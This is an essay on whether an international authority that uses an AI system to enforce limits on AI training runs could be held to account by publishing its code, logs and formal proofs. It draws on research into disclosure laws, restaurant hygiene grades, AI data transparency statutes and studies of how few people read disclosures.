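# Whether anyone can use disclosure: who could check an enforcement AI from what it publishes

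## What is disclosure meant to do, and who is it for?

Disclosure is the release of information by the party that holds it, whether or not anyone uses it. Governments have long used it to regulate. Fung, Graham and Weil, in *Full Disclosure* (2007), trace the idea at least as far back as 1906, when the United States made producers list the ingredients of food they shipped between states. After the crash of 1929, Congress made publicly traded companies publish their assets and liabilities, and later laws extended the method to factory pollution, mortgage lending and school results. Researchers who study these rules have focused much of their work on whether the intended recipients see the information, understand it and can act on it. The same questions apply to a proposal that an authority using an AI system to enforce rules could let outsiders hold the authority to its mandate by publishing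 how the system works and what it does.

An enforcement AI, or enforcer, is an AI system that detects and stops breaches of a narrow set of rules. The term also covers the authority that runs the system. As a hypothetical example, suppose that a treaty forbids certain AI training runs, the long computations on thousands of specialised chips that produce a new AI model. An international authority operates an AI system that looks for such runs and shuts them down. The system cuts off a data centre in a small member state, whose government protests that the machines were running a weather model.

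The authority publishes its source code, a log and a formal proof. Source code is the text that programmers write and a computer turns into a running program. A reader could hope to learn from it how the enforcer makes decisions, such as which signals it collects from a data centre and what conditions must hold before it cuts the power. A log is a record of what a system observed, decided and did. The small state would turn to the log first, because it is asking about one particular night. A formal proof is a mathematical proof written so that a program can check every step. This one covers every night, including future ones, and its conclusion is that the enforcer cannot act outside its mandate, whatever it observes. The proof takes as given a specification, which is an exact statement of what the system is supposed to do.

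The weather model example shows why a reader might need all three. If the specification lets the enforcer act whenever it estimates a high probability of a breach, the enforcer could shut down a weather model on bad evidence without exceeding its mandate, and the proof would still be sound. A reader could find the mistake only in the log, if at all, and might find its cause in the code.

### Two traditions of openness

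Lawyers in the United States tend to distinguish two kinds of openness rule. Kwoka and Dupey's *Targeted Transparency as Regulation* (2021) illustrates the first with the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public access to government records. Laws of this kind apply to all records, not just those that are useful or easy to follow, and do not require agencies to create any particular information. Their defenders appeal to citizenship and a right to know, and until recently seldom asked for measurable results.

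The second kind is targeted transparency, which is a rule that compels an organisation to publish specific, standardised facts so that users' responses push it towards a policy goal. In *Targeting Transparency*, Weil, Graham and Fung (2013) give the example of the US law that puts calorie counts on menus in the hope that both restaurants and their customers will help reduce obesity. Another example is car safety. After a series of fatal accidents in which sport utility vehicles rolled over, Congress passed a law in 2000 that led to star ratings for each model. Five stars meant a chance of 10 percent or less that the car would roll over in a single-vehicle crash, and one star meant 40 percent or more. The ratings were meant to lead buyers to avoid the bad models and manufacturers to redesign them. Fung and colleagues call this chain from publication to changed conduct the action cycle.

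Kwoka and Dupey examine what happens when a legislature applies rules of the second kind to government itself, for instance by making agencies publish analyses of their regulations or their officials' conflicts of interest. This is the closest legal parallel to the invented enforcer, which is a public authority with a narrow job. But a national agency answers to a legislature that can order it to publish and to courts that can make it comply. Fung and colleagues found that targeted transparency does not work without enforcement, meaning that someone checks for missing or false reports and penalises them. Only the states that set up an international authority could do this for it, and some of them may own the data centres it inspects.

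The invented authority has also mixed the two traditions. Its aim is specific, as in targeted transparency: it wants to show that it keeps to a mandate. Its method is to release everything in raw form to anyone who cares to look, which is how freedom of information works. (It may hope to win trust as well, though the philosopher Onora O'Neill, whose argument Nguyen (2022) takes up in *Transparency is Surveillance*, thinks that transparency and trust pull against each other.)

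Most disclosure rules don't identify a reader as specific as a car buyer choosing a car in a showroom. Fung and colleagues list five design features that targeted transparency policies share: a purpose, a set of disclosers, a scope, a format with a means of delivery, and enforcement. The list doesn't include an intended reader. The policies they examined name the disclosers carefully but describe the users in very general terms, usually as "the public" or, in the US campaign finance law of 1971, "the electorate". This has an advantage, because nobody can foresee every use of a published fact, and an open-ended rule leaves room for new users. But it also means that the people who draft the rule may never ask whether any actual group could use what is disclosed.

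### When publication reaches nobody

David Heald, who studies transparency in public finance, distinguishes nominal from effective transparency in his 2006 essay "Varieties of Transparency" and again in *The Uses and Abuses of Transparency* (2022). Transparency is nominal when an organization appears to comply with the relevant laws and standards, but obstacles to understanding keep the information from reaching its audience. Effective transparency requires an audience that can get the information, understand it and use it. The difference depends on the audience as much as on the document, so the same release can be effective for an accountant but only nominal for everyone else.

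Heald sketches nominal and effective transparency as curves over time. They rise together at first, but then effective transparency levels off and falls while nominal transparency keeps rising. He calls the widening gap the transparency illusion. The curves are not based on data, but he gives reasons to expect this shape. Organisations learn what the rules require and become skilled at reporting in approved ways, and the volume of material can overwhelm readers. He adds that a government might even overload readers on purpose, to make a transparency law ineffective without repealing it.

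His own case is the United Kingdom, which international indices rate highly for openness about public money. His earlier article *Fiscal Transparency* (2003) found a large gap there between rhetoric and practice, citing among other things the government's frequent changes to its definition of public spending. The later essay adds the example of public-private partnerships. For more than 25 years the Treasury said it favoured these deals because they gave better value for money, but in May 2018 the chief executive of the civil service told a parliamentary committee that the key motive had been to keep liabilities off the government's balance sheet.

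American drinking water is a plainer example, because its intended readers were ordinary households. In 1993 a microbe in Milwaukee's water supply made some 400,000 people ill, and three years later Congress ordered water authorities to tell their customers about contaminants. According to Fung and colleagues, the resulting reports used technical terms, could be a year out of date, did not connect the figures to health risks, and gave no way of comparing one town with another. This is nominal transparency almost by definition. In Washington, D.C., the water authority assured customers in its reports that their water was safe, while officials had known for years of high levels of lead. Even a chemist reading those reports could have missed the lead, partly because they did not cover anything that entered the water after it left the filtration plant, and the old lead pipes lay beyond that point.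 An enforcer's log could have the same defect if it began only after an earlier program had decided which data centres looked suspicious.

Heald also distinguishes event transparency, which reports results, from process transparency, which shows how an organisation works. He divides process into procedures and operations. His example is a university, where the rules for marking examinations are procedures and the marks each examiner gave each script are operations. An annual count of shutdowns would report events, but the three items the authority publishes all concern process. The enforcer's source code is closest to the marking rules, and its log is closest to the marks. The proof fits less neatly because it is a claim about the procedures. Heald thinks process transparency is the kind most likely to overwhelm readers with information.

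### What it takes to hold someone to account

Suppose now that the small state has capable people and that they read the log entry for the night in question. That would not be enough to make the authority accountable to them under the definition given by Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), he defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. A forum is a specific person or body, such as a minister, a court, a parliament or an audit office. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

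Publication supplies only some of the first part. The state can download the entry, but nobody at the authority has a duty to reply if it asks why the enforcer mistook a weather model for a prohibited run, or whether a human looked at the case before the power was cut. Publishing the entry also doesn't give anyone the authority to rule on the complaint or the means to get the power restored. Bovens accepts that open government is a very important prerequisite for accountability, since a forum needs information to work with. But he holds that transparency does not amount to accountability, because it need not involve scrutiny by any specific forum. He also wants the account to be owed to a particular forum rather than given to the world at large. When the audience is simply the general public, Bovens (2005) describes the forum as more "virtual" and groups it with God and one's conscience.

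Some scholars would drop the third element, the possibility of sanctions, and say that reporting, justification and debate are enough. Bovens insists on it because it separates being held to account from simply providing information. The disagreement matters little here, since a file on a website involves neither debate nor sanctions and so meets neither definition.

A better defence of publication starts from Bovens's broad account of consequences. They can be informal, such as having to explain oneself in front of television cameras, and they need not come from the forum that did the scrutiny. Ombudsmen and audit offices often cannot enforce anything, but they expose waste, and a parliament then puts pressure on the minister. Similarly, a newspaper might find the weather model in the log, and member states might then threaten to cut the authority's budget. That could well happen, but only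 if someone finds the entry and sees what is wrong with it, someone else has power over the authority, and the two are in touch. The consequences would also have to fall on the authority and its officials, because a program has no career or reputation to lose, though its operators can change it or switch it off.

### The possible readers

Audience capacity is the skill, time, access and power that a group of readers can use to understand a disclosure and act on it. The table describes all four for the readers the invented authority might expect. The entries are rough judgements about an imaginary case, and nobody has measured any of them.

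| Audience | Skill | Time | Access | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens | Enough for a plain summary, rarely for code or proofs | Minutes | Public material | Votes and protest at home, no direct hold on the authority |
| Large states | Technical agencies and AI specialists of their own | Ample | Public material and their own intelligence | Funding, diplomacy, refusal to cooperate |
| Small states | A few specialists at best | Scarce | Public material and what allies share | Weak alone, greater in a coalition |
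| Legislators and courts | Legal and political; they hire the rest | Scarce for legislators; courts are slow | Can demand evidence at home, perhaps not from an international body | Strong at home, doubtful beyond |
| Journalists | Good at finding a case, seldom at reading code | Days or weeks for a promising story | Public material, leaks, interviews | Publicity |
| Specialists in software, proofs or AI | High, each in a narrow field | Little unless someone pays | Public material, more under contract | Professional reputation |
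| Rivals: developers and states that the enforcer constrains | Often high | Ample, since they have much to gain | Public material and full knowledge of their own sites | Lobbying, litigation, evasion |
| Other AI systems | Uneven, and hard for a layperson to verify | Nearly unlimited | What their operators give them | None of their own |

Skill and power mostly belong to different readers. A proof specialist who found a hole in the specification would have no authority to order a remedy, and a judge who could order one in their own country would need the specialist to explain the hole. Large states come nearest to having both skill and power, but they are also likely to host many of the data centres under inspection, so they have reasons to press some findings and keep quiet about others. Rivals may well be the most diligent readers. A developer whose run the enforcer stopped will search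 the log for errors, which is useful to everyone, while a developer planning a secret run will search the code for blind spots.

Because of that second developer, access depends partly on timing. Heald contrasts transparency in real time with transparency in retrospect, where an organisation works undisturbed for a period, prepares its report and only then answers questions. He expects constant reporting to disrupt the work and to encourage organisations to make it look better than it is. An enforcer has another reason to delay, since a live log would show evaders what it had noticed. But delay harms the small state, whose data centre stays offline until the entry appears.

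Few people expect every audience to read disclosures for itself. Michael Schudson argues in *The shortcomings of transparency for democracy* that making government information public does not make it equally available to all. The usual hope is that those who read it will pass it on. *Conceptualizing financial transparency* describes the theory that audit results flow from an attentive audience of users to the inattentive audiences in the electorate. Fung and colleagues found that intermediaries, such as community groups and environmental advocates, were pivotal in several American disclosure systems, but that the conditions for such groups to form are demanding and often outside a legislator's control.

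American local government shows what happens when no such group exists. An accounting rule change, GASB 77, made local governments report what their tax incentives for business cost them. *Does Transparency Improve Public Policy?* uses a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change over time among governments subject to a rule with the change among others, and finds no discernible effect on the use of incentives. Surveys and interviews with elites, along with comparisons between subgroups, suggest that disclosure works only where pressure groups can use it to hold elected officials to account. That explanation is less secure than the null result because it relies on what respondents reported and on how the sample is divided. If it is right, disclosure is less likely to work for the enforcer than for a city council, because the council's critics can threaten it at the next election,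 while critics of an international authority would first have to persuade a government to take up their case.

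## When has mandatory disclosure changed behaviour?

Some disclosure laws have done better than the rule on local tax incentives. Fung, Weil and colleagues (2004), in *The Political Economy of Transparency*, compared eight laws to find out why some work and others do not. They break the action cycle into six steps:

1. A government sets up a disclosure system.
2. Organisations publish new information.
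3. Users notice the information and work out what it means for them.
4. Users act differently.
5. The organisations notice the change in users' actions and work out what it means for them.
6. The organisations change what they do.

The cycle can break at any of these steps. A pollution limit or a tax gives a factory a clear signal, but if a law only makes the factory publish its emissions, the result depends on how readers respond, and managers have to guess what those readers want.

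Fung and colleagues say that a disclosure law has effects if it changes what users and disclosers do, but is effective only if those changes significantly advance the law's purpose. Their example is the nutrition label, which Congress required to reduce heart disease, cancer and other chronic illnesses. If shoppers keep choosing cookies by price and taste, the label has no effect. If they switch to cookies with fewer calories but a lot of saturated fat, the label has an effect but is not effective, because the risk of these diseases depends heavily on saturated fat. It is effective only if enough shoppers choose cookies low in saturated fat.

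Whether users respond to disclosure depends mostly on whether the information becomes embedded in the routines they already use to make decisions. Fung and colleagues give three conditions. The information must have value to users, meaning that it helps them get something they want and that they have a real choice to make. It must fit their routines in format, time and place. American schools publish report cards, for example, but a family choosing a house won't find them in the estate agent's office. Users must also be able to understand the information, and many shoppers can't understand a label that lists protein and carbohydrate.

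The same conditions apply to the discloser at steps 5 and 6. A school with a poor report card may respond if enrolment falls, because it cares about enrolment. A carmaker may see that buyers are avoiding a model that rolls over easily, but it needs three or four years to design a new one. A cereal company may blame falling sales on a competitor's advertising when its customers want less sugar.

### Eight American laws

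Fung and colleagues graded each law on how far it had changed behaviour. A highly effective law significantly changed the behaviour of most users and disclosers in the intended direction. A moderately effective one changed the behaviour of a substantial portion of them but left gaps or had unintended consequences. An ineffective one changed behaviour little or in the wrong direction.

| What organisations disclose | Main users | Where the cycle held or broke | Grade |
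|---|---|---|---|
| Company finances | Investors and analysts | Investors trade on the reports, and managers watch the share price | High |
| Restaurant hygiene in Los Angeles | Diners | Diners see a grade at the door, and restaurants see their revenue change | High |
| Mortgage lending | Community groups and regulators | Groups put pressure on banks, with regulators behind them | High |
| Nutrients in packaged food | Shoppers | The label is in the right place, but many shoppers misunderstand or ignore it | Moderate |
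| Releases of toxic chemicals | Regulators and environmental groups | Regulators responded, while home buyers and most residents did not | Moderate |
| Chemical hazards at work | Workers and employers | Some employers switched chemicals, but few workers could use the information | Moderate |
| Medical errors in hospitals | Patients and large buyers of health care | Patients relied on doctors, family and friends, and often had little choice | Ineffective |
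| Plans to close a plant | Workers and communities | People understood the notice but could do little about it | Ineffective |

The rule on workplace chemicals failed most of its intended readers at step 3. From 1983 the federal government required manufacturers and employers to give workers safety data sheets, which describe a chemical's hazards and the precautions to take. Three studies found that workers understood about 60 percent of the information on the sheets on average. Even employees with at least 15 years of schooling understood only about 66 percent in one of the studies. The sheets were also unreliable. Researchers checked 150 of them for health effects, first aid, protective measures and exposure limits, and found only 11 percent accurate on all four.

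Even a worker who had an accurate sheet and understood it might be unable to do much, because changing jobs is hard and a single employee can rarely change conditions in a factory. All the documented cases in which disclosure and training helped workers came from workplaces with unions, and more than 90 percent of private-sector workers had no union. But the rule did change how some companies behaved. In one survey, 30 percent of employers said they had switched to safer chemicals, and manufacturers and their corporate customers found the sheets useful for exchanging information. Companies with their own chemists probably benefited most from reading the sheets.

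Borrowers did not use banks' mortgage data to choose a bank either, but advocacy groups and regulators did use it. Under a 1975 law that Congress strengthened in 1989, banks publish their lending by race, gender, income and neighbourhood. Advocacy groups used the figures to build public cases against particular banks and then negotiated with them. The groups might not have had enough power to succeed alone. Disclosure kept influencing banks because regulators could refuse them permission to merge with or acquire other banks. Under the Community Reinvestment Act, regulators consider the same data in these decisions, and banks tended to improve their lending before they applied.

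It is harder to say how much the data helped borrowers. Home loans to black borrowers rose by 94 percent between 1993 and 2000, and loans to Hispanic borrowers by 140 percent. But Fung and colleagues cite one study that attributes part of the growth in minority lending to the expansion of government-backed loans. Another found that most of the growth came from lenders not covered by the Community Reinvestment Act, and credits low interest rates and a strong economy as well as the fair-lending laws. Banks clearly responded to the groups and the regulators, but the grade of "highly effective" looks generous.

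The plant-closing law shows that clear information is not enough. Since 1988 large employers have had to give workers 60 days' notice of a closure or mass layoff. Workers can understand the notice without an expert, and it reaches exactly the people it concerns. But many of them had worked for one company most of their lives and had little experience of looking for another job, and the notice did not create any new jobs. Paul Starr, who reviewed the 2007 book for The American Prospect, adds that the notices come too late to affect the company's decision. Studies found at most a modest benefit, mainly for workers who found new jobs straight away.

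Mandatory disclosure of toxic releases had large effects, but it is unclear how well it worked. In 1986 Congress required factories to report how many pounds of each toxic chemical they released. Journalists treated weight as a measure of danger and wrote about the "worst polluters", which gave managers a reason to cut total pounds even if the more harmful chemicals remained. Reported releases fell by about half in a decade, but some of the decline came from new ways of estimating them. Some companies promised drastic cuts nearly a year before the first figures came out. An organisation can therefore respond to disclosure before anyone has read it, as long as its managers expect readers to react.

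The success rate of three in eight can't be generalised to all disclosure laws, because Fung and colleagues chose laws that were mature, had strong public mandates and had attracted a lot of research. Weak or short-lived laws rarely meet those criteria. The federal government alone adopted 133 disclosure policies between 1996 and 2005, according to a count Starr quotes from the book. The grades also depend on other people's studies. These vary in method and often test only one link of the chain, and one later ran into serious trouble.

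### The restaurant grades of Los Angeles

In 1998 Los Angeles County began grading restaurants A, B or C for hygiene and having them post the grade in the window. In a 2003 study, the economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie found that hygiene scores rose by 5.3 percent where restaurants had to post their grades. Revenue rose by 5.7 percent at restaurants with an A and fell by 1 percent at those with a C. Hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by about 20 percent. Every step of the action cycle seemed to have worked.

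Few findings in this field have had as much influence. Nearly 30 jurisdictions adopted restaurant grading afterwards, and *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) reports that officials or commentators cited the fall in illness in 61 percent of the enactment debates it could identify. Ho and his colleagues had meant to build on the result, and were designing a randomised trial of restaurant grades in Seattle and the surrounding county, with hospital admissions as one of the main outcomes. But admissions varied so much by chance that the trial would struggle to detect even a 20 percent fall, so they re-examined the Los Angeles result to see why a fall had been so easy to detect there.

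The original study added a second comparison to the difference-in-differences design that researchers used on the tax-incentive rule. Let *F* be the change in hospital admissions for foodborne illness from before grading to after it, measured in logarithms so that it is roughly a percentage. Let *D* be the same change for other digestive disorders, such as ulcers, which restaurant hygiene shouldn't affect. The effect of grading should then be

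(*F* in Los Angeles − *F* in the rest of California) − (*D* in Los Angeles − *D* in the rest of California).

The first bracket removes the effect of anything that changed foodborne illness across the state. The second removes the effect of anything that changed digestive admissions in general in Los Angeles, such as a change in how its hospitals admit patients. The remainder is the effect of grading only if, without grading, foodborne illness in Los Angeles would have followed the same path as in the rest of the state.

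Jin and Leslie compared Los Angeles with Northern California using data for 1995 to 1999. Ho and colleagues obtained hospital admissions from 1983 to 2009 and found that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history had struck the south of the state shortly before grading began. Admissions in Los Angeles peaked in 1994 and were already falling when the first grades went up. Northern California had no such peak, so the comparison made the end of the outbreak look like an effect of the grades. Ho and colleagues also applied the original method to other counties in Southern California, none of which had changed its grading policy, and found nearly the same "effect".

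They also found that the statistical model did not quite calculate the expression above. It assumed that admissions for foodborne illness and for other digestive disorders followed the same trend outside Los Angeles, so a statewide fall in foodborne illness could look like an effect of the grades. When Ho and colleagues removed this assumption and compared Los Angeles with the rest of Southern California, the effect disappeared. It also disappeared when they kept the whole state as the comparison but added campylobacter, a common foodborne infection that the original study had left out.

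Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion in a published reply, reporting that the decline in Los Angeles is still pronounced compared with central and northern California. They accept that it is not statistically significant compared with the rest of Southern California, and suggest that the grades may have had spillover effects on neighbouring counties. This is possible, and illness in those counties did fall most sharply around 1998, but it had begun to fall before 1995. A spillover would also have to be about as large as the effect in Los Angeles itself to produce these results, whereas the outbreak explains them without that assumption.

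The grades may still have prevented some illness. In a working-paper version, Ho and colleagues explain that a few outbreaks account for most hospital admissions, so methods that avoid false alarms cannot detect even a substantial effect. But nobody has shown a health benefit in Los Angeles. The Transparency Policy Project, which Fung, Graham and Weil founded, nevertheless has a web page reporting falls of 13 to 20 percent in hospital admissions.

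The evidence for the earlier links of the chain is stronger. Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on hygiene scores and customer demand, and say they have no evidence against them. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study conducted with the city of San Francisco and the review site Yelp, provides some separate support. It found that posting hygiene scores on Yelp reduced purchase intentions by 12 percent for restaurants with low scores, relative to those with higher ones. A prominent alert reduced them by a further 9 percent, and restaurants that had received one alert were less likely to receive another. The hygiene scores themselves should be treated with more caution, because the Transparency Policy Project notes some evidence that inspectors became more lenient over time. Diners do seem to respond to a simple grade, and restaurants to diners, but whether the grades reduced food poisoning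 is still an open question.

### Disclosure laws for AI

Advocates of openness about AI have often taken the nutrition label as their model. They want developers to publish what data they used to train a model, much as a food company lists what is in a can of soup. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, examine the laws that resulted, chiefly a Californian statute known as AB 2013 and the European Union's AI Act. They identify three gaps between what such laws promise and what they deliver. (Daniel Ho, who led the restaurant reanalysis, is one of the co-authors.)

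The specification gap is the mismatch between a law's goal and the facts it requires companies to publish. AB 2013 requires a high-level summary of the training data, including whether it contains personal information. A Californian who wants to know whether a developer used her medical blog can't learn that from a summary. She would need a way to submit the blog and get a yes or no, and Shen and colleagues found no current policy that requires developers to offer this.

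A disclosure law has an enforcement gap if nobody checks whether companies publish what they should, or whether it is true. Nutrition labels are a poor model for enforcement. In 1994 the Food and Drug Administration tested random samples and found that 48 percent of products misstated their vitamin A and C content, and the government then gave up random testing. AB 2013 does not assign enforcement to any agency, and the likely penalty is at most $2,500 per violation. An honest developer could face a much more expensive copyright lawsuit based on what it disclosed, so saying little may be cheaper. The European law is stricter, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover for breaches of its transparency provisions. But fines don't make disclosures easier to verify, since an outsider with access only to the finished model can seldom tell whether a general statement about its training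 data is true.

Lastly, the impact gap is the gap between publishing information and developers changing what they do. Most consumers could not absorb a full account of a model's training data, and those who could might have no alternative to switch to, because nearly every large developer trains on as much of the internet as it can get. Companies can also comply in ways that defeat the purpose. When US law began to require labels to declare sesame as an allergen, companies started listing it as an ingredient in more foods, since they were less likely to be penalised for declaring too much than too little.

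The first responses to AB 2013 fit this account. OpenAI posted a short document that names broad categories such as publicly available data and data from partners. Google published a similarly brief statement covering all its generative AI services, and Anthropic gave the most detail. Shen and colleagues judge that none of the three is specific enough to protect anyone's personal data or copyright. xAI, the developer of the Grok models, sued to block the law, calling it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" that would help competitors rather than consumers. Shen and colleagues wrote just after the statute came into force, so they could examine what companies posted but not whether it changed anyone's behaviour. The impact gap they describe is therefore still a prediction, though a well-founded one.

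A government agency that describes its own use of AI is a closer comparison to the invented enforcer. Australia requires most of its national agencies to publish an AI transparency statement in clear, plain language. For *The Creation and Analysis of Government AI Transparency Statements in Australia* (2026), Pan, Gong and colleagues searched for statements from 173 agencies in November 2025. They found statements for 101 agencies and none for the other 72, though they may have missed a few because they searched by title.

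The median statement had only 498 words, about a ninth the length of a typical mobile app's privacy policy, but it was just as hard to read. A standard formula put it at a level that requires some college education. Pan and colleagues also scored the statements on four aspects of plain language, such as everyday words and freedom from jargon, and the average was 1.55 out of 4. GPT-5, an AI model, did the scoring, and a human expert checked only ten statements, so the exact number deserves less weight than the general picture. Other documents from the same government websites scored only slightly better, at 1.84.

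The statements' omissions are more relevant to an enforcer. Social services agencies commonly assure readers that a human makes the final decision, but they rarely explain how the human reviews a case or how often a reviewer overrules the system. The government of the small state with the weather model would want those details. Many agencies also exclude systems that follow fixed rules, because their definition of AI covers only systems that infer how to produce an output. Pan and colleagues point out that this exclusion covers rules that a computer learned from data and engineers then froze. If the rule that shut down the data centre had been derived from past cases and then fixed, an authority could use the same definition to leave it out.

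The Australian study examines documents but does not measure whether anyone read them or what the agencies did afterwards. It covers step 2 and part of step 3 of the action cycle.

### The enforcer in the action cycle

The same six steps apply to the weather model. At steps 1 and 2, the member states require the authority to publish, and it releases its code, log and proof. The authority would write its own log, much as a factory estimates its own toxic releases, whereas in Los Angeles a county inspector decides the grade and the restaurant only has to display it. Unless someone else can compare the log with what happened at the data centre, the authority could improve its record by changing how it counts.

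Step 3 is a mixed case. The small state has lost a data centre and wants to know why, so the information is very valuable to it. But its officials have no routine for reading such a log, because they had no reason to look at it before the power went off. They are much like a patient who has never compared hospitals and suddenly needs one. Even if they understand the entry, they may learn of the mistake too late to prevent the damage, like workers who receive notice that their plant will close.

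The comparison with restaurants fails completely at step 4. A diner who sees a C can walk to the next restaurant, and the manager soon notices the empty tables. The small state cannot hire a different enforcer, and its machines would be under the same enforcer in any other member state. It might be able to leave the treaty, but other members could well take that as a sign that it was planning a forbidden run. Fung and colleagues list lack of choice as one reason even a well-designed disclosure system can fail. Those who cannot leave have to respond through political or legal action. The state could petition the authority's governing council, bring a case if the treaty provides a court, or join other states in withholding funds. All of these take longer than choosing another restaurant, and most need allies.

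Political action also makes the signal at step 5 harder to interpret. A government will protest that its run was innocent whether the enforcer shut down a weather model or caught a breach of the treaty. Unless someone separates the two kinds of complaint, the authority can't learn from them, and it may respond at step 6 by making the enforcer more reluctant to act. That would reduce complaints but let real breaches through, so disclosure would have changed the authority's behaviour without achieving its purpose. Something similar may have happened after New York and Pennsylvania published report cards on heart surgery, when surgeons performed more operations on healthier patients.

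Mortgage lending is the most useful precedent because the cycle there did not depend on customers leaving. Member states could copy it by making a review of the log a condition for renewing the authority's budget or mandate. Officials who expected such a review might correct mistakes in advance, as banks improved their lending before they applied to merge. The parallel is limited because American regulators had legal power over the banks and were not in the mortgage business, whereas some of the states reviewing the enforcer would own data centres it inspects. A review every year or two would also come too late to help the small state.

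## How much do people read, and how many readers are enough?

A council or newspaper can find problems in an enforcer's log only if somebody reads it. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, the American law professors Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010) argue that the intended readers of disclosures hardly ever read them, and that lawmakers should stop relying on disclosure. They searched the statutes of California, Michigan and Illinois and found several hundred that require it. They then reviewed other researchers' studies of such rules and concluded that mandated disclosure regularly fails, partly because too many steps between the lawmaker and the reader have to go right.

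Ben-Shahar and Schneider distinguish overload from accumulation. Overload is too much information in one disclosure, such as a loan agreement that explains every fee in dense type. Accumulation is too many disclosures for one person to pay attention to. A better form can fix overload but not accumulation.

Their 2014 book, *More Than You Wanted to Know*, develops the second problem, with mortgages as its main example. After the financial crisis, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US agency, merged two confusing federal forms into one. It hired a research company to test several versions and produced a form that did well in its experiments. But that form is one of about 50 that a borrower receives when signing for a real mortgage, and together they easily run to more than 100 pages. Other agencies, states and courts require the rest, and the bureau can't remove them. Ben-Shahar and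 Schneider compare people's attention to a common pasture. Each lawmaker who adds a form leaves a little less attention for every other form, and has no reason to take that loss into account.

The invented enforcer would have both problems. A log of every signal from thousands of data centres would overload any reader, though the authority could help by adding a good index or summary. It could do nothing about accumulation, because officials in the small state would also receive reports from other international bodies, however clear the log was.

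Disclosers sometimes overload readers on purpose, as Heald suspected governments might. *Information Flooding* (Schulz 2015) gives the example of Wells Fargo, an American bank that began to process each day's payments from largest to smallest. Accounts ran out sooner that way, so more payments incurred an overdraft fee. One 18-year-old customer paid $111 in fees for an afternoon's shopping, when she would have paid $22 under the old system. The bank had disclosed the change as a single bullet point in a long document. A judge found that it had gone to great lengths to bury the disclosure there, and that it had reordered payments only to collect more fees.

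### Should lawmakers presume that disclosure fails?

Ben-Shahar and Schneider want a presumption against mandated disclosure, although they accept that it may sometimes help. Ryan Bubb, a law professor at New York University, disagrees in *TMI?* (2015), his review of their book. He accepts much of their diagnosis, including the evidence that people avoid hard decisions. In one study the book cites, half of patients wanted their doctor to choose their treatment. In another, employees typically spent less than an hour choosing their retirement plan investments. But Bubb thinks the right response is to test each disclosure and keep the ones that work.

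His best evidence is a study of salad dressing by the economist Alan Mathios. Before 1990, producers usually put nutrition labels on low-fat dressings and left them off high-fat ones. When Congress made labels mandatory, sales of the fattiest dressings fell significantly. In theory, the new labels should have told shoppers little, because shoppers should already have taken a missing label as a bad sign, but evidently they had not.

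Bubb also points out that a disclosure can change the behavior of people who don't study it. When Starbucks posted calorie counts, the average purchase had 6 percent fewer calories. Surveys found no significant improvement in customers' knowledge of the counts, but more customers mentioned calories, health or nutrition when they explained their choices. The numbers may have worked mainly as a reminder. A reminder is not enough for checking the enforcer, because nobody can judge a shutdown without understanding the log entry.

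Later research has weakened another of Bubb's examples. He contrasted the apparent success of restaurant grades in Los Angeles with grades in San Diego and New York, which had no measurable health benefit. In San Diego nearly every restaurant got an A, and in New York a restaurant's score one year did little to predict its score at later inspections. Bubb wanted to know what Los Angeles had done better, but a reanalysis by Ho and colleagues left little success to explain. This doesn't undermine his method, since careful testing exposed the problem, but it leaves one fewer success to weigh against the failures.

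The two sides disagree less than their language suggests. Bubb expects that honest testing would lead to the repeal of many existing mandates. Fung and colleagues graded roughly three-quarters of disclosure laws as moderately or highly effective, and he doubts that so many work. The main problem for him is that forms accumulate. If lawmakers test them one at a time, all 50 mortgage forms could pass and the borrower would still read none of them. A trial at real mortgage signings would be better than a laboratory test, because the new form would have to compete with the others. But it would not measure how much attention the new form takes from them.

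Ben-Shahar and Schneider are also writing about a particular kind of reader, an inexperienced person making an unfamiliar decision while dealing with a specialist. The small state's officials fit that description fairly well, but a large state's technical agency does not, so the evidence about borrowers and patients is little help in predicting how it would read a log.

### Measurements of reading

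Privacy policies give a sense of how much material an ordinary person would have to read. McDonald and Cranor (2008), in *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies*, took the policies of 75 of the most popular websites and found a median length of 2,514 words. At 250 words a minute, a typical speed for someone with a high school education, that is about ten minutes. They estimated that an average American internet user visited 1,462 different sites a year. Reading each policy once would therefore take

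1,462 × 10 minutes ≈ 244 hours a year,

or 40 minutes a day, at a time when people spent an estimated 72 minutes a day online. Their low and high estimates were 181 and 304 hours. The number of websites is the weakest part of the calculation, because McDonald and Cranor had only weekly and monthly counts and had to extrapolate to a year.

Someone with plenty of time can spend ten minutes reading a policy, so the main obstacle for them is the number of policies. But the policies were also hard to use. In an online experiment with 212 participants, McDonald and Cranor asked people to find the answers to five simple questions in a policy, such as whether the company could put them on a marketing list. The median time was between 18 and 26 minutes, depending on the policy, which is longer than the estimated ten minutes for reading a typical policy from start to finish.

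The study measures what reading would cost, not how many people read. *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2009) counted how many shoppers on software companies' websites opened the licence agreement, the contract that says what a buyer may do with the software. It used records of the exact web pages people opened and how long they stayed. The version published in 2014 covers 48,154 monthly visitors to 90 companies. Only one or two shoppers in every 1,000 opened the licence, and most of those read no more than a small part of it.

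People say they read more than browsing records show. Bakos and colleagues cite a survey in which 60 percent of students said they skim or read parts of a standard contract before agreeing to it. The browsing records deserve more weight because they show what people did when they weren't being surveyed.

Making the licence easier to find doesn't seem to help much. In *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?*, Marotta-Wurgler found that a more prominent licence had little effect on how many shoppers read it. The few who did read it were just as likely to buy when the terms favoured the seller.

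Company accounts should attract keener readers, since readers can make money from them. American public companies file their annual reports in an online database called EDGAR, which records every request for a document. Loughran and McDonald (2017), in *The Use of EDGAR Filings by Investors*, examined the records for 2003 to 2012. Investors requested the average public company's annual report only 28.4 times in total on the day of filing and the day after. The median company's report had just nine requests on the first day, according to a passage of the study quoted in Advisor Perspectives' *Who Reads Financial Reports* (2018).

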